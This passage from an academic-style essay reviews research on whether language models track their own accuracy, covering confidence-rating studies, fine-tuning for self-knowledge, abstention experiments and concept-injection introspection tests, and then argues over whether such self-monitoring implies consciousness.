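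Cacioli instead used a version of Dayan's information measure on four small open models, which answered trivia questions in their own words. Token probabilities removed between 15% and 30% of the uncertainty about whether an answer was right. In Dayan's example, the participant's confidence ratings removed about 16%, using only two levels of confidence. An earlier version of Cacioli's paper reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. Cacioli withdrew this claim after discovering that the automatic scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers because it did not recognize them inside longer sentences. In the corrected data, the relationship is weaker on one set of questions and absent on the other, and four models are too few to establish it.

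The confidence a model states also depends on the rating scale. Dai and Wang tested six models on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the three most frequent ratings made up 78% to 92% of each model's responses, and nearly all ratings were multiples of five. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models' ratings clustered near the top instead of spreading across the new range.

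Dai and Wang report efficiencies between 0.62 and 0.92 on the usual scale of 0 to 100, and slightly higher ones on a scale of 0 to 20. These figures can't be compared with human ones because Dai and Wang calculated d′ from the confidence ratings, which Cacioli advises against, and because their formula for meta-d′ is actually the formula for type-2 d′, which shifts with a person's willingness to say "sure". If "sure" means anything above 90% of the scale, it covers ratings of 19 and 20 on the 20-point scale and 91 to 100 on the 100-point scale. Changing the scale can therefore change how many answers count as sure, and so change the score, even if the model's insight stays the same. The finding that ratings cluster on a few round numbers doesn't depend on that formula.

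### Training a model to know what it knows

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, asked whether they knew the answers. They then tried to improve the match between what the models said they knew and what they answered correctly. They made many copies of a model with small random changes, scored each copy on both kinds of question, and moved the original towards the copies that scored best. A copy earned two points for a correct answer with a "yes", one for any answer with a "no", and none for a wrong answer with a "yes".

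In the smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, type-2 d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93. The published figures imply that the model answered "yes" to 58% of the questions it got right both before and after this training, but that its "yes" rate on questions it got wrong fell from 50% to 23%. Accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement did not come from easier questions.

GPT-5.2 had almost the same score, 0.94, but it answered "yes" to 95% of the questions it got right and 77% of those it got wrong. It also got 85% of the questions right, compared with 42% for the small model. Type-2 d′ corrects for neither difference, so the similar scores don't show that the two models had equally good insight.

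Park and colleagues also tried to rule out that a model answers "yes" whenever a topic looks familiar. They taught the small model facts about fictional events and then trained its self-knowledge on ordinary trivia only. Its type-2 d′ for the fictional facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they take as evidence that the model draws on its own internal state. But the share of fictional questions on which its self-report matched whether it answered correctly fell from 54% to 49%, while its accuracy stayed at about 51%. A type-2 d′ of 0.65 is compatible with those figures only if the model answered "no" to nearly every question. The score would then depend on very few "yes" answers, so it is poor evidence of self-knowledge about new facts. The improvement on ordinary trivia is much better supported.

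### What stated confidence tracks

A system can have a measurable confidence signal without using it. To test whether language models use theirs, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 64% to 69%. Its token probabilities from the first round predicted its abstentions about ten times as strongly as the difficulty or wording of the question did.

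The researchers also added a pattern of activity to another model, Gemma 3, while it was answering. The abstention rate ranged from 7% to 67%, depending on the direction and strength of the addition. They had obtained the pattern by comparing trials on which the model strongly favoured an answer over abstaining with trials on which it favoured one only weakly, so adding more of it was almost certain to reduce abstention. The predictions from the first round are better evidence because the option to abstain did not yet exist.

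Stated confidence also predicted abstention, even after controlling for token probabilities, although it was a worse guide to accuracy. The two kinds of confidence were only modestly correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4). Kumaran and colleagues relate this to Fleming and Daw's second-order model, in which confidence draws on evidence partly separate from that behind the answer. They say the pattern is consistent with such a model but doesn't prove it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) traces the stated number to an internal state that forms while the language model is answering, so the number isn't simply made up on request.

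Later work makes it less clear that this state is about accuracy. In Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, then decided whether to give each answer to an imaginary user or to output "I don't know". Their ratings predicted this decision much better than they predicted whether the answer was right. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, Kumaran removed the part of the rating that token probabilities explained. The remainder still predicted the decision (typical area under the curve 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

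People's confidence isn't purely an estimate of accuracy either, since payments and penalties can shift it. Kumaran didn't run the same experiment on people, so the finding doesn't establish a difference between models and humans. But it does mean that a model's "90% sure" may be closer to "I would stand by this answer" than to an estimate of the chance of being right.

### Reports of internal states

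Some experiments test self-monitoring more directly. Researchers find the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, add it to a model's activity while the model processes unrelated text, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes how this method, which Lindsey used to study introspection, has spread to tasks in which a model must also say where the injection was. It cites work by Lederman and Mahowald in which models could detect an injection without reliably identifying the concept.

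The simple version of the test is vulnerable to response bias, a familiar problem. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injecting a concept into a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, made "yes, I detect a thought" more likely, but increased "yes" answers to questions like "Can humans breathe underwater?" by just as much. The injection had made the model more likely to say "yes" in general, without producing insight. According to the paper, larger models may not have this problem.

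Asking a model to locate a change avoids the problem of bias toward answering "yes", because that bias doesn't help it choose among ten positions. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, used such a task and found two groups of components with different roles. One group influences whether the model reports any change, and the other helps select the position. Interfering with the first group could stop the model from reporting a position even though the second group still supplied information about it. In signal detection terms, this looks like a strict criterion for reporting, even though useful information is available.

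*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes a test similar to the experiment in which people imagined stripes while looking for them. A model that processes pictures might receive a photograph of a laptop while the researchers inject the concept "airplane". It has to name the object in the picture, say whether there was an injection, and name the injected concept. It succeeds only if it reports "airplane" as the injected concept and not as the object in the picture.

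In all these experiments, the researchers can check a model's report against something they put in the model themselves. An accurate report would show that the model has some access to its own internal activity, but not that the activity was conscious, for the same reason that an accurate confidence rating doesn't show that a person saw the stripes.

### The argument from AI

These findings suggest a short argument against the view that monitoring requires experience.

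1. Some artificial systems track their own accuracy.
2. Those systems have no experience.
3. Therefore, tracking one's own accuracy does not require experience.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the first premise is well supported. Servajean and Servajean found substantial metacognitive sensitivity in all three of their models, and the much simpler networks of Webb and colleagues have it too. At least for abstention, Kumaran and colleagues' comparison with difficulty and wording makes it unlikely that models rely only on superficial cues, as an observer would by saying "sure" whenever the stripes have high contrast.

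Nobody has measured whether the second premise, that these systems aren't conscious, is true. It is a natural assumption about a network that sorts handwritten digits, but more contested for language models. Someone who holds that consciousness is simply self-monitoring would reject it and conclude from the first premise that these systems are conscious to some degree. Replying that they obviously aren't assumes that the theory is false, which the argument was supposed to show. A less committed theorist could say that the systems lack the right kind of monitoring. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, for instance, also require information to be widely available throughout a system, so on their view accurate confidence alone wouldn't make a machine fully conscious.

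Asking the model whether it is aware would not help. In human studies, the evidence that someone lacked awareness is mostly what they said. Such reports are imperfect but useful because they vary with the conditions, as GY's did between the two halves of his visual field. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, including many descriptions of what it is like to see, doubt and remember. Its developers then train it further, which can change how it describes itself. It could fluently describe an experience, or deny having any, whether or not it had one.

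Experimenters add to the problem when their prompts describe the model's mind to it. The system prompt in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) tells the model that it has "perfect privileged access to your internal confidence". A prompt in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) tells the model that the researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind. Such wording may be harmless in a test that the researchers can score. But if a model given these instructions described its inner life, there would be little reason to treat the description as evidence.

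Human reports also depend on instructions and learned words, so they differ from language models' reports partly in degree. But people learn words like "see" and "blurry" while looking at things, and listeners have reason to think these words describe experiences, because they use them for their own experiences and share the speaker's biology. These reasons don't extend to a language model. A report that changed reliably with a model's internal state would be more informative, but it would still be evidence of access to that state rather than of experience.

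### Whether it is the same ability

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion may be about a different ability from the one people have. Token probabilities are the clearest example, because they come from the calculation that selects the answer, and no further process needs to evaluate that answer. Someone who thinks real self-monitoring requires representing one's own mental states can say that token probabilities don't involve any. But the standard signal detection model describes human confidence in much the same way, as a reading of the evidence behind the answer. If token probabilities don't count as monitoring, much of what psychologists measure in people may not count either.

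Stated confidence is closer in form to the human ability, since Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its own earlier answer and asked it to judge that answer. It is also more likely to involve imitation. People write "I'm 95% sure" far more often than "I'm 93% sure", and the round numbers that Dai and Wang found may reflect that habit. Servajean and Servajean say they make no claim about whether their models monitor themselves or only mimic people who do.

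Most of the language model experiments also differ from the disputed human cases in subject matter, since they concern facts or sentences rather than faint or masked stimuli. Nothing in a trivia question obviously corresponds to an unseen pattern. Webb and colleagues' networks do judge faint pictures, but of the systems discussed, their monitoring is the least like a person's.

The two premises are therefore hard to defend for the same system. It is easiest to accept that a system has no experience when it is as simple as a digit classifier, but the monitoring in such a system is easy to dismiss as mere calculation. As systems become more like people, by judging their own answers, describing their internal states and changing their behaviour as a result, their monitoring becomes harder to dismiss, but it also becomes less safe to assume that they have no experience.

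### If the second premise is granted

Some people accept the second premise, that GPT-5 has no experience, for reasons unrelated to monitoring, such as the view that experience requires a living body. If they are right, a system without experience can separate its right answers from its wrong ones about as efficiently as healthy people do in some tasks. High metacognitive efficiency would then not prove that an animal, a patient or a machine is conscious without some further reason to link efficiency to consciousness. Michel's defence of efficiency as a marker would have to rest on facts about how human brains work, which is already where Michel's evidence comes from.

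The argument would also support conscious inessentialism for this one ability. But even if GPT-5 has no experience, every accurate human confidence judgment could still depend on a conscious feeling of being right.
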